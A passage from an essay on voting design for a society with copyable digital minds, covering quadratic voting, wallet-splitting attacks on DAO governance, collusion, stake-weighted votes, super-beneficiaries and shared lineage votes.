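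Lineages can gain this much only if voters may buy fractions of a vote. With 441 copies, each Ada has less than a quarter of a credit. If the smallest purchase is one vote for one credit, as in Georgescu and colleagues' model, 100 credits can buy at most 100 votes, so making more than 100 copies gains nothing.

| How the state allots credits | No copies | 21 copies | 99 copies | 441 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
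| 100 fresh credits for each copy | 400 to 600 | 610 to 600 | 1,390 to 600 | 4,810 to 600 |
| 100 credits per lineage, fractions allowed | 400 to 600 | 437 to 600 | 490 to 600 | 600.2 to 600 |
| 100 credits per lineage, whole votes only | 400 to 600 | 436 to 600 | 490 to 600 | 490 to 600 |

The cap on whole votes stops Ada when she acts alone, but it would not stop her whole side. If all 40 supporters were digital minds and each made 99 copies, they would have 4,000 votes without any extra credits.

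If each Ada receives her own 100 credits, the weight ratio between her and a neighbour is 1. If 100 Adas share 100 credits, a neighbour has 100 times as many credits as each Ada but can cast only 10 times as many votes. The state can therefore report the inequality in the same election as either 100 to 1 or 10 to 1. The ratio of votes is the better guide to influence over the river, because votes decide the result.

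The 1,390 votes would be a failure of the rule if they came from sybils, because 99 of the supposed beneficiaries would not exist and the votes would overstate the proposal's benefit. If the copies are people, each has one identity and interests of her own, and the proposal may benefit more people than it hurts. Lalley and Weyl's theorem, like May's, takes the list of voters as given. It also assumes that voters' values are independent, but 99 of the new voters have values copied from one person.

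### Splitting tokens among wallets

Researchers have a lot of data on this kind of splitting from blockchains. A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a group whose members vote through a blockchain, usually to spend a shared treasury or change shared software. Most DAOs give each member one vote per token. To limit the power of large holders, some designers propose giving a wallet with *w* tokens √*w* votes. But anyone can open new wallets, and nobody can tell which wallets belong to the same person.

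Defenders of quadratic voting have argued that transaction fees would make splitting tokens across wallets unprofitable. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, test this with a model of an attacker who has a budget of *a* tokens. She pays *p* once to set up the attack and *c* per wallet to move tokens into it and vote from it. The DAO may also require a minimum wallet balance. She divides her remaining tokens among as many wallets as she likes to maximize her votes.

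Their first theorem covers every rule that bases votes only on the balance of a wallet. Choose any balance *m* that earns some votes, and call the number *f(m)*. An attacker with at least 2*m* tokens can fill at least *a*/(2*m*) wallets of that size, so she gets at least

*a × f(m) / (2m)*

votes, which is proportional to her tokens. Costs change the numbers without changing the proportionality, because the setup cost reduces *a* by a fixed amount and each wallet now takes up *m + c* tokens of the budget instead of *m*. However steeply a designer discounts large wallets, a rich attacker's votes grow at least as fast as her holdings.

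For quadratic voting, they also work out the best attack. The attacker should put the same amount in every wallet, since a token adds more votes to an emptier wallet than to a fuller one. With *x* tokens in each, she can fill (*a − p*)/(*x + c*) wallets and gets

*(a − p) × √x / (x + c)*

votes. Larger balances mean more votes per wallet but fewer wallets. The expression is highest when *x = c*, so she should keep exactly as much in each wallet as she pays to use it. Ignoring rounding, her total is

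*(a − p) / (2√c)*.

Suppose a voter has 100 tokens and each wallet costs a hundredth of a token, with no other setup cost. She can spend 50 tokens on 5,000 wallets and divide the other 50 equally among them, which gives her 500 votes, compared with 10 from a single wallet. Doubling her budget would double her votes, while doubling the wallet fee would cut them by only about 29%.

To estimate what this would cost, Bennett and colleagues replayed 50 proposals, the ten most recent from each of five DAOs as of April 2026. They recalculated each voting wallet's votes under quadratic voting and worked out how much an attacker would need to match the total. They used the fees and token prices of the time and assumed no setup cost. These are the averages for each DAO.

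| DAO | Cost to match all votes, one vote per token | Cost under quadratic voting, with splitting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 times |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 times |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 times |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 times |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 times |

On Uniswap, the same 74,900 dollars in a single wallet would give the attacker only 0.38% of the votes she needed, so nearly all of her power comes from splitting the money across wallets. According to the formula, about half of it goes to fees. The rest stays in her wallets as tokens, which she can sell after the vote. A steeper discount for large wallets makes the attack even cheaper. If votes grew with the fourth root of holdings, matching the Uniswap vote would cost about 1,300 dollars.

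The replay assumes that honest holders keep their tokens where they are and do not turn out in greater numbers to stop an attack. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge the turnout assumption but think the discount is too large for extra turnout to make up. If honest holders split their tokens as efficiently as the attacker, the DAO would in effect return to one vote per token, but holders would pay many more transaction fees.

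They assess three remedies. The first is *proof of personhood*, which tries to give each human a single credential, for example by scanning their body or examining whom they know. It can intrude on privacy and exclude people who can't or won't enrol, and it protects a vote only if buying enough credentials costs more than the vote is worth. The second is to raise the cost of each wallet through deposits or longer holding periods. This reduces the attacker's votes per token, but her votes still grow in proportion to her budget. A fee that rose with each wallet a person opened could change that, but charging it would require knowing who owns which wallets. The third, which they prefer, is to combine quadratic voting with another safeguard, such as a second chamber or a requirement that a minimum number of verified people vote in favour.

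### When each identity is a mind

Some of these remedies would be useless to a state that faces copies instead of wallets. Proof of personhood confirms that a real person stands behind each identity, and Ada and all her copies would pass. Her copies would also count toward any required minimum number of verified supporters. Rising fees become practical, however, if the state keeps a register of lineages, because the register would show how many copies each lineage has made.

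A mind is also likely to cost more than a wallet. If Ada can buy votes with money, Bennett and colleagues' formula shows how much this cost limits her votes. Suppose she has 100,000 dollars to spend and running a mind until the vote costs 1,000 dollars. She gets the most votes by running about 50 Adas, each with 1,000 dollars to spend on votes. Together they cast 1,581 votes, while Ada alone could have cast 316. If a mind costs ten dollars, she does best with 5,000 Adas, who spend ten dollars each on votes and cast 15,811 in total. Her votes rise by a factor of 10 when the price of a mind falls by a factor of 100.

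Fees do stop people with small budgets from gaining votes by copying themselves. Making one copy multiplies Ada's votes by √2 but costs her *c*, so it helps only if she would otherwise have spent more than 2*c* on votes. If the fee is 1,000 dollars a mind, nobody with less than 2,000 dollars to spend on the river vote gains by copying herself.

An attacker can abandon a wallet after the vote without harming anyone. But if the law forbids deleting a copy, Ada has to plan for the copy's whole life, not just the weeks before polling day, which could raise *c* considerably. If copies earn their own living, however, *c* approaches zero, and the number of votes that even a small budget can buy is limited only by the hardware available to run voters.

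The refund in Lalley and Weyl's original version makes the problem worse. When one Ada pays for votes, the organisers share her payment equally among the other 198 voters. Of those, 99 are also Adas, so half of the money returns to her lineage.

### Deals between voters

Even if every voter has one verified identity, voters can get the square-root gain by cooperating. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, show how two people can do it. Suppose Ada cares only about the river, Ben cares only about the school, and each has 100 credits. Alone, each casts 10 votes for their own cause. If both put 50 credits into each cause, the river and the school each get twice √50, or about 14.1 votes, which is √2 times as many as before. With *n* people and *n* causes, the factor is √*n*, the same as if each person had split their credits among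 *n* identities.

Yu and colleagues studied the use of quadratic voting by Optimism, a blockchain project that pays developers for useful work they have already done. Optimism used the rule in the first round of the programme, and the voters were selected community members who could not split their tokens among several wallets. In Yu and colleagues' model, a project's score is the sum of the square roots of the tokens each voter gives it, and the fund is divided in proportion to the scores. If one voter gives 100 tokens to a single project and another gives 25 tokens to each of four others, the first project scores 10 and the others score 5 each. The first project receives a third of the fund, whereas it would receive half if the organisers averaged the allocations. Optimism switched to averages in the second round and to versions of the median in the third and fourth. It allocated more than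 100 million dollars over the four rounds.

Such deals are hard for strangers to keep under a secret ballot, because once Ben has put 50 credits into the river, Ada does better by putting all of hers there too. Ada's copies may not have this problem, because each can predict what the others will do. Copies have something to trade only once they have diverged and no longer agree about everything. If 100 Adas had 100 credits each and came to care about 100 different causes, trading could get them 100 votes for each cause instead of 10.

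Soon after he and Lalley proposed the rule, Weyl (2015) used approximations in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* to study how well the version with money holds up, including against collusion. Georgescu and colleagues explain that in his analysis, a group pays least if each member casts the group's average number of votes. Ten votes cost one voter 100 dollars, but ten voters casting one each pay 10 dollars in all. Georgescu and colleagues object that a member whose own bill rises would refuse to join, so they consider only deals in which nobody loses. That objection is reasonable for strangers but weaker for a lineage whose members care about one another.

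Mutual concern distorts the result even without a deal. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that a related rule for funding public projects leads to overspending when contributors value benefits to other people. The same reasoning applies to votes. Suppose each of 100 Adas values a benefit to any other Ada a tenth as much as one to herself. Each then values the river at 1 + 0.1 × 99, or 10.9 times her own gain, and buys 10.9 times as many votes. Each Ada's gain is counted once through her own votes and again through those of her 99 copies. A fixed budget of voice credits prevents this overspending, but the Adas can still trade.

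### Discounting votes from people who agree

If copies tend to vote alike, the state could give less weight to voters who usually agree with each other. The idea comes from *quadratic funding*, in which a sponsor adds money to people's donations. If donors give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of their donations. This equals the donations themselves plus a subsidy from the sponsor of 2√(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ) for every pair of donors *i* and *j*.

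Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* to pay less for pairs who fund the same things. He multiplies each pair's payment by

*M / (M + T)*,

where *T* is the sum of √(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ) over all the projects both donors support, and *M* is a number the organisers choose. However much two donors give to a project, they can never extract more than 2*M* from the sponsor.

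Miller, Weyl and Kanich point out that the quadratic-voting total is the square root of the quadratic-funding total, so a discount designed for funding also works for votes. Suppose *M* is 25 and two voters each spend 25 credits on the river. Without a discount, they cast 10 votes in total. If they agree on nothing else, *T* is 25 and the factor is one half, so they have √75, or about 8.7, votes. If they also each spend 25 credits on the same side of three other questions, *T* is 100 and the factor is one fifth, so they have about 7.7 votes.

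The difference is larger for a lineage. If 100 Adas had fresh credits and spent them identically on all four questions, they would have 228 votes on the river instead of 500. A hundred strangers who agreed about the river and nothing else would have 355. The discount therefore reduces the copies' votes more, but the lineage still gains by growing, because each new Ada forms a new pair with every existing one. Two hundred Adas would have 452 votes, nearly twice as many as a hundred.

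If the Adas share 100 credits, the discount can even help them. In the earlier case where the river is the only question and everyone spends everything on it, the discount reduces both sides before any copying, to 188 votes for and 277 against. Neighbours who each spend 100 credits overlap heavily, so each pair keeps only a fifth of its weight. With 99 copies, each Ada has one credit, and two Adas overlap so little that they keep 96%. The proposal then passes by 314 to 277, whereas without the discount it would fail by 490 to 600. Ada needs only 55 copies to win with the discount, compared with 441 without it.

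Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, report that pairwise discounting fails their technical definition of resistance to collusion. They propose rules that pay for agreement between social groups instead of between individuals. In the later version by Miller, Weyl and Kanich, a person can belong to several groups, with weights that add up to one. For each pair of groups, the rule adds up each group's contributions from members who don't belong to the other group, then multiplies the two sums and takes the square root.

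In the voting version, if everyone belongs to exactly one group, each group casts votes equal to the square root of the total credits its members spend. With lineages as the groups and fresh credits for each copy, 100 Adas spend 10,000 credits and cast 100 votes, so the proposal fails by 490 to 600. If the Adas also have to share 100 credits, they cast 10 votes however many of them there are, and the rule is copy-resistant. The weight ratio is then 100 in both votes and credits.

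### Working out who belongs together

That calculation assumes that the state knows who belongs to which lineage. Gitcoin, the crowdfunding platform that uses Miller, Weyl and Kanich's rule, had to infer groups from incomplete data. It first looked at public records of the events donors had attended and the organisations they had joined, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then put donors in the same group if they had supported exactly the same set of projects. Attackers could easily avoid being grouped by each adding small donations to a different set of other projects.

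Ada could do the same. With eight questions on the ballot, 128 different sets include the river, enough to give each of 100 Adas her own. If each spends 99 credits on the river and spreads one credit over the other questions in her set, the rule treats them as 100 separate groups. Together they cast 995 votes on the river, almost as many as they would without the discount. A maker who designs minds could also give them different hobbies, accents and favourite causes without changing their views on the river. If the state began to measure similarity in some other way, the maker could vary whatever it measured.

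Gitcoin settled on treating the donors to each project as a group, so someone who supports five projects belongs to five groups. An earlier formula had stronger guarantees against large groups, but most groups overlapped so much that it reduced the differences between projects, and people at Gitcoin worried that good projects no longer stood out. Of 38 funding rounds since late 2023, 32 used the later rule or a blend of it with ordinary quadratic funding, and those rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. All eight round managers whom Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed thought the later rule distributed money better, though half worried that it weakened the incentive to take part. One of the three researchers worked part-time for Gitcoin during some of the project.

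One of those managers also complained that donors who independently reached the same conclusion lost influence. A reader of Buterin's proposal had raised the same problem, giving the example of people who care about climate change and support every project that addresses it. Buterin replied that the formula restarts each period, so the penalty does not build up, but he agreed that the formula puts strong preferences at a disadvantage. He thought this was often acceptable because close-knit groups already have other ways to cooperate and need the subsidy less.

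His reply is more convincing for subsidies than for votes. A project with a smaller subsidy can still raise money from its supporters, but voters who lose part of their vote have no other official say. Discounting votes because they agree also gives less weight to the independent judgements that make a majority likely to be right.

Better sybil detection would not remove the problem if it looked only at votes, because two people who always agree can leave the same voting record as one person with two accounts. *New Online Communities* (DuPont, 2024) used a neural network to find likely sybils by their similar voting behaviour, and merging them shrank the network of voters by 2 to 5%. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) treats all voters who want the same results as one bloc, whether or not they know each other. That makes sense for measuring how concentrated power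 is in a DAO, since a bloc can dominate one without any fraud.

New kinds of minds may agree unusually often for reasons unrelated to copying. Suppose 50 digital minds from 50 separate lineages all vote against every bill that would make it easier to delete them. A discount based on voting records would treat them much as it treats 50 Adas, and would weaken their votes on the bills that threaten them most. A register of lineages would leave their votes intact, because none of them is a copy of another.

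## Votes weighted by interests or stakes

In quadratic voting, voters show how much they care by how much they spend. A state could instead estimate how much a question matters to each being and weight her vote accordingly. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) defend the underlying principle that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They define a *stake* as the difference the choice makes to someone's interests, which include everything that helps her flourish, not only her finances. Strong feelings about an issue do not create a stake by themselves.

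If votes should be weighted by stakes, equal votes suit national elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. Where stakes are very unequal, Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal votes are disrespectful, because they subject people with a lot to lose to people who hardly care. Someone with no stake gets no vote, so the principle determines both who votes, as the all-affected principle does, and how much each vote counts.

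### Why weighting can raise total welfare

Suppose the 40 supporters of the river proposal drink from the river, and cleaning it would be worth 3 units of welfare to each of them. The 60 opponents get their water elsewhere and would each lose 1 unit through higher taxes. The proposal would bring total gains of 120 units and total losses of 60, but under equal votes it fails by 40 to 60. If votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, each supporter's vote counts three times as much as an opponent's, and the proposal passes by 120 to 60.

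Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general result. Let *Iᵢ(x)* measure how well person *i* fares under option *x*. In a vote between *x* and *y*, her weight is

*|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|*,

where *f* can rise more slowly at higher levels of welfare, so that gains to the badly off count for more. If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the side with more at stake in total wins, and so the winning option always has the higher sum of *f(Iᵢ)* across the population. In the river example, *f* was a straight line. If it were the square root, a poor voter whose welfare would rise from 1 to 4 would have a weight of 1, and so would a well-off voter whose welfare would fall from 121 to 100.

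Weighted votes also can't produce cycles, as majority votes sometimes do. Suppose one voter values the river at 10, a school at 1 and a tram at 0. A second values them at 0, 3 and 2, and a third at 2, 0 and 3. By two votes to one, the river beats the school, the school beats the tram, and the tram beats the river. If each vote is weighted by the difference between the voter's values for the two options, the river beats the school by 11 to 3 and the tram by 10 to 3, and the tram beats the school by 3 to 2. However, the state has to work out separate weights for each pair of options, because someone may care a lot about the choice between the river and the school but very little about the choice between the school and the tram.

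Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even a state that knew everyone's stakes would need a vote, because stakes show how much a decision matters to people but not which option they favour. An official can know that a dam will change the lives of those who live below it without knowing whether they want it.

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defends weighting votes by stakes as a way of giving people control over their own lives. In its example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. Equal votes would defeat every proposal two to one, while stake-weighted votes would pass all three, so each person would get her way on the proposal that matters most to her.

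### Interests and property

"Stake" can also mean what somebody owns, as when an investor has a stake in a company. We call this a *property stake* to keep the two meanings apart, because whether copying oneself increases one's voting power depends on which kind of stake determines the weight of a vote.

If votes are weighted by interests, each copy who would benefit from a clean river adds a new stake. When each being has a stake of 1, Ada's 99 copies turn a 40 to 60 defeat into a 139 to 60 win, as they do under a head count. If each of the 60 opponents had more to lose, with a stake of 3, she would need 141 copies to win instead of 21.

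Copying adds less weight when the copies have to divide a benefit than when each receives it in full. Suppose the proposal would pay Ada's lineage 10,000 dollars in total. A hundred Adas would get 100 dollars each, and if a dollar is always worth the same, their combined stake equals the stake Ada would have had alone. But an extra dollar usually matters more to people who have less money. If Ada and her copies start with nothing and welfare grows with the square root of money, the hundred small payments are worth ten times as much as one large payment, so copying multiplies the lineage's weight by ten.

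If votes are weighted by a conserved quantity, such as property or computing hardware, copying oneself adds no voting power. Suppose Ada has 39 allies and 60 opponents, each with one unit. Her side wins once she holds more than 21 units. With 22, she wins by 61 to 60, whether she votes as one person or divides her units among a hundred Adas with 0.22 each. Dividing them lowers the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest from 22 to about 4.5, although her lineage is as powerful as before. But even without copies, her 18% of the country's units is enough to overturn the 60 to 39 majority among the other voters. With more than 99 units, she would outvote everyone else combined.

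Weighting votes by tax paid would, over time, reward anyone who copied an employable mind, because each copy with a job pays tax on new wages. Splitting one existing tax bill among a hundred copies, by contrast, gains no votes. Weighting votes by hardware is safer in this respect, because an extra copy needs a machine to run on, and that machine would carry the same vote if it stood idle.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by a theory of justice, which could give the poor more weight than the rich. They note that old property qualifications for voting relied partly on proportionality, because people thought political decisions concerned only taxpayers, but they do not want power to depend on wealth. Angell and Huseby accept that someone with many investments will sometimes have more interests at stake than a poor person, but deny that larger sums always mean stronger interests.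 A few poor people who stood to lose a site important to their traditional way of life might have more at stake than a billionaire who stood to lose a fortune.

### What happens when votes follow property

Companies and blockchain organisations already allocate votes by property stake, and a state could learn from their experience. In *Voting in corporations*, Alan Miller (2021) asks which rules shareholders cannot manipulate by moving shares among people who agree with one another. He proves that a rule prevents this only if its result depends solely on the fractions of shares held by supporters and by opponents. Caps on a large holder's votes don't prevent it, and neither do square-root rules, which reward splitting shares among owners just as they reward splitting holdings among wallets. The theorem applies to Ada and her copies because they are like-minded owners. A state that cannot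 tell who belongs to which lineage therefore can't reduce the voting power of a large fortune without giving its owner a reason to divide it.

British companies faced the same problem in the eighteenth century, so in 1767 Parliament barred shareholders from voting until they had held their stock for six months. Readers of *Ideas wanted* proposed a similar waiting period for copies. In the early nineteenth century, shareholders often had one vote each, regardless of how many shares they owned. Miller reports that share-splitting may have contributed to the change to one vote per share, now the usual rule.

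Counting shares stopped the splitting but left small owners exposed. *⿻ Voting*, a chapter in *Plurality*, a book on collaborative technology, describes the "51% attack", in which someone buys 51% of a company and strips its assets at the other owners' expense. The danger would be greater in a state that weighted votes by property, because a lineage with most of the property could vote itself the rest and gain votes by doing so.

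Low turnout makes concentration worse. Suppose only a quarter of each side votes, so Ada has 9 allies and 15 opponents voting. She now needs more than 6 units instead of more than 21. Large owners are also more likely to vote, since someone with one share in a million has little reason to study a resolution. Token holders can often pass their votes to a delegate, but according to Plurality, delegated votes tend to concentrate among a few delegates. An attacker has to match only the tokens that actually vote, and Bennett and colleagues calculated the cost of their attacks on DAOs on that basis.

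In a head count, by contrast, abstention can favour people with high stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that a minority who care a lot may win because many of the majority do not vote. If 21 of the river proposal's 60 opponents abstained, it would pass by 40 to 39. They also warn that abstention sometimes leaves out important interests, so it is an unreliable substitute for weights.

One reason property votes are easier to accept in a company than in a country is that a shareholder who dislikes the company's policies can sell, whereas a resident who dislikes what the Adas have done to the river would have to leave her home. *Trading and Shareholder Democracy* (Levit, 2023) explains that investors choose how much to own according to their preferences and the share price.

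### Whether copies have separate stakes

A state that weights votes by stakes has to decide how many stakes a lineage of a hundred copies has. It could hold that each copy has her own stake, or that they all share one, in which case counting each copy separately would count the same stake a hundred times.

The case for separate stakes is strongest when a vote affects what the voters experience. If pollution makes a hundred Adas ill, there are a hundred illnesses. Their suffering is also easier to compare than that of two strangers. A reader's comment on *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone who can compare two experiences within one brain should be able to compare them between two identical brains. The post's author is less sure, because the same brain in a different body or environment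 might not feel the same pain. Even so, if the original Ada's illness counts, there seems to be little reason to give a copy's illness no weight at all.

The case for giving copies a single stake is stronger when they share a project. Suppose Ada has spent twenty years restoring a water mill, and all her copies remember the work and want to see it finished. A hundred Adas may care about the mill, but it can be finished only once, and they have spent only twenty years on it between them. Shulman and Bostrom's doubt about whether an exact copy is a new person supports this view, because if the copies are all one person, they share one life's work.

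But the state would count a hundred stakes if a hundred unrelated volunteers had come to love the mill, even though there would still be only one mill. Ada's copies inherited their attachment, as many children do when they grow up in a family business. A copy who would be heartbroken if the mill fell down has something to lose, however she came to care about it.

Shared memories have a similar effect. When one Ada dies, the others still remember everything up to the day of copying, so less memory is lost than when a human dies and nobody else remembers her life from the inside. The Ada who dies still loses her own future. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind who could have lived for a long time may have an especially strong claim if someone deletes it young.

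Most votes probably affect interests of several kinds. Suppose nine tenths of Ada's stake in the river comes from the mill and one tenth from swimming, and the state counts the mill once for the whole lineage. A lineage of *m* members then has a combined stake of

*0.9 + 0.1m*.

With 99 copies, this comes to 10.9 and the proposal fails by 49.9 to 60, but with 201 copies it passes. Counting shared projects once makes copying less effective, but the rule is copy-resistant only if the copies have no separate interests. Their separate stakes will grow as they live apart and make new friends and plans.

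The copies' votes could arguably be discounted even if their stakes are separate, because copies who agree all push in the same direction, while independent voters partly cancel one another out. According to Plurality, 10,000 unrelated votes have about as much influence as 100 votes that always go together. A hundred Adas could have far more power than a hundred strangers with the same weights. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem requires weights, not power, to be proportional to stakes. If a hundred Adas really would suffer a hundred times as much as one, a state that discounted their votes because they agreed might choose the option with less total welfare.

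### Super-beneficiaries

A digital mind might dominate a stake-weighted vote without copying itself. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They prefer this term to "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a being that gains more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose.

A mind could become a super-beneficiary by thinking faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect that minds on suitable hardware could run at least thousands of times as fast as humans, so a year of electricity might give one of them thousands of years of experience. Designers could also leave out the boredom and satiety that limit human pleasure. Human pains may be stronger than human pleasures because a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing within moments, while no single meal brings a comparable gain.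 An engineered mind need not have this imbalance.

In the river vote, one supporter with a stake above 21 would overturn the result. Suppose the country votes on whether to give a year's spare electricity to a mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human. If the state counts subjective time, the mind stands to gain a thousand years of life. It would outvote the 100 other voters by 1,000 to 100 even if each of them stood to lose a year's worth of welfare. The mind has this advantage only in decisions about things it can use, so a super-beneficiary without a body has no stake in where the city puts its wheelchair ramps.

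Stake weights would also rule out a compromise that Shulman and Bostrom favour, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest. They compare this with giving everything to one group or the other, and think it would be nearly ideal for both, because an economy of digital minds could be so rich that 0.01% of it would satisfy most human wants. But a vote that maximises total welfare would give the humans' share to super-beneficiaries whenever they could gain more from it than humans would lose.

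Giving priority to the worse off helps somewhat. If *f* is the square root, a blissful mind whose welfare would rise from 10,000 to 10,201 gets a weight of only 1, the same as the poor voter whose welfare would rise from 1 to 4. The protection fails if the super-beneficiary starts out miserable. A company that wanted heavily weighted votes would then have a reason to build minds that suffered until they got the outcome its client wanted.

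The forum post objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. They define super-beneficiaries as individuals, yet the first path they list is rapid reproduction. A large population may have high total welfare even if neither its members nor the group as a whole is unusually efficient at producing it. The post concedes that they may simply have put the passage under the wrong heading.

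If votes are proportional to stakes, a thousand ordinary copies have the same total weight as one super-beneficiary, a mind with a thousand times the usual stake. Under one person, one vote, the copies have a thousand votes and the super-beneficiary has one. Equal votes therefore limit the power of a super-beneficiary but not that of a large lineage. Giving each lineage a fixed share of the votes limits both only if the state also ignores how strongly members feel.

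The post also expresses doubt that some minds can feel more intense pleasure than others, partly because it is hard to say what would make one being's pleasure more intense than another's. If every conscious mind has the same maximum intensity of pleasure, designers could not create heavier votes by making pleasures stronger, but they could still do so by making minds run faster or feel happy more often.

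### Who measures the stakes

Rough estimates of voters' stakes are often good enough to choose the better option. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) gives an example from Cambridge, Massachusetts, which considered allowing taller buildings to provide more affordable housing. The example assumes that 10% of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, with a stake of 100 each, and that 90% are homeowners with a stake of 1. If all votes counted equally, the homeowners would block the buildings, although allowing them would produce more than ten times as much welfare. If an official weighted the votes by stake, any estimate above 9 for each renter would be enough to get the buildings approved.

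A rule's *distortion* measures how badly it can go wrong when there are many options. It is the total welfare of the best option divided by that of the winner, in the worst possible case. If a rule uses only voters' rankings and never chance, its distortion has no upper limit. If voters choose their favourite and the state weights each vote by the gap between the voter's best and worst options, the distortion is at most the number of options, so with five options the best has at most five times the winner's total welfare. Errors in the estimated gaps raise this limit in proportion, so an error factor of 3 would raise it to 15.

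Copies could make the errors much larger. If an official cannot decide whether a hundred copies of Ada have one stake or a hundred, their total stake is uncertain by a factor of 100, in addition to any error in estimating each person's interest in the river.

Assessment also gives voters a reason to exaggerate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, nobody gains by voting against her real preference. Before then, however, each voter would gain by persuading the assessor that she cared more than she did. The assessor could ignore individual claims and give the same weight to everyone in a category, such as renters, but a maker could respond by creating more minds in the categories with the largest weights.

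An engineered stake is harder to deal with than an exaggerated one because it is real, just as a copy is harder to deal with than a sybil because the copy is a real individual. If a company builds a mind that will be in agony unless the river proposal passes, ignoring the agony would abandon the principle of weighting votes by stakes, but counting it would reward the company for putting someone in danger of suffering.

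Whoever assesses stakes holds a lot of power, especially if she also has to apply a theory of justice. Angell and Huseby object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's approach builds a theory of justice into the weights, although citizens disagree about justice and should decide the matter together. They add that the approach could defeat its own purpose, because a disadvantaged voter may use her extra weight to support unjust policies. Their own proposal avoids both problems by basing weights only on how much a decision affects people. The state would still need to know each person's interests, how important they are to her and how much the decision would affect them. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that collecting this information might be difficult and intrusive. Citizens could vote on who should assess stakes, but they would need weights for that vote too.

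Flanigan and her co-authors suggest avoiding the need to assess stakes by giving each voter a fixed amount of voting power to divide among several elections, like a budget of voice credits. This works best if voters have similar total stakes across the elections, which would not be true in a population that included super-beneficiaries.

### Giving every agent's preferences an equal say

Another way to contain super-beneficiaries is to stop comparing how strongly different beings feel. Economists usually represent someone's preferences by a utility function whose unit is arbitrary, so multiplying all of Ada's utilities by a thousand describes the same choices. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, look for a common scale that gives every set of preferences equal influence. They focus on how one person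 should act when unsure which moral theory is true, but expect their arguments to apply to comparisons between people as well.

A simple method is to set everyone's best outcome to the same value, say 1, and everyone's worst outcome to another, say 0. Critics argue that this gives too much influence to anyone who sorts outcomes into two groups, good and bad. They prefer to equalise the *variance* of each person's utilities, which is the average squared distance of those utilities from their mean.

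To see the difference, take four unrelated yes-or-no questions and treat all 16 combinations of results as equally likely. If a voter has stakes *s₁* to *s₄* in the questions, her utility has a variance of

*(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²) / 4*.

Giving everyone the same variance means giving everyone the same sum of squared stakes, which works like a budget of voice credits under quadratic voting. If the sum is 100 and there are four questions, a super-beneficiary with a stake of 1,000 in every question and a human with a stake of 1 in every question both get a weight of 5 on each. Someone who cares only about the river gets a weight of 10 there, twice as much. Equalising everyone's best and worst outcomes would instead fix the plain sum of the stakes, and that person would get four times as much weight on the river as the other two.

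This normalisation stops the super-beneficiary from dominating, but it also ignores real need. A mind whose survival depends on all four questions has half as much influence over the river as a neighbour who cares mildly about the river and about nothing else. A company could exploit this by designing voters who care about only one issue.

The result also depends on which questions the state includes in the normalisation. If it normalises each yes-or-no vote separately, everyone has the same weight and the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote. MacAskill and his co-authors therefore favour normalising across all the decisions that might arise, although they accept that this would be much harder in practice.

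Shulman and Bostrom raise three objections to methods of this kind. A digital thermostat, if it has preferences, could get as much say as a complex mind. The methods also ignore emotion, which people normally use to judge how strong a desire is. And a powerful agent with good alternatives to cooperating may refuse to join a scheme that gives it no more weight than an agent without power or good alternatives.

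Normalisation also does not prevent dishonesty. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, notes that agents can gain by lying under any such method that avoids outcomes everyone could improve on and does not make one agent a dictator. For example, a voter could pretend to care only about the river.

Equal say also doesn't stop copying, because it applies to each agent separately. It removes any advantage Ada has from feeling more strongly than her neighbours. But her 99 copies count as 99 more agents, so a vote on the river alone again comes out 139 to 60. To prevent this, the state would have to treat the whole lineage as one agent, and the Adas would have to agree on what that agent wants.

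## A fixed share of votes for each lineage

One way to treat a lineage as a single agent is to give it a single vote, which the original and her copies share however many of them there are. Ada's lineage of 100 adds one vote to those of her 39 allies, so her proposal still fails by 40 to 60.

Shulman and Bostrom suggested that makers might share their votes with their duplicates, but didn't explain how. A reader of *Ideas wanted* proposed that everyone who has a vote today should keep it, and that anyone who makes a copy, digital or biological, should divide their voting power with it, so that the total stays constant. The reader argued that if copies start with their maker's opinions, the political balance shifts only when somebody changes their mind. In *After Alignment*, Dearnaley and Herd discuss an ethical system for the far future with a similar rule, in which emulated humans get one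 vote per original and AIs and animals get none.

Resemblance alone doesn't justify making the Adas share a vote. Identical twins also start life as near duplicates, and nobody objects to each having a whole vote, because parents can't produce large numbers of twins just before an election.

### Three ways to use one vote

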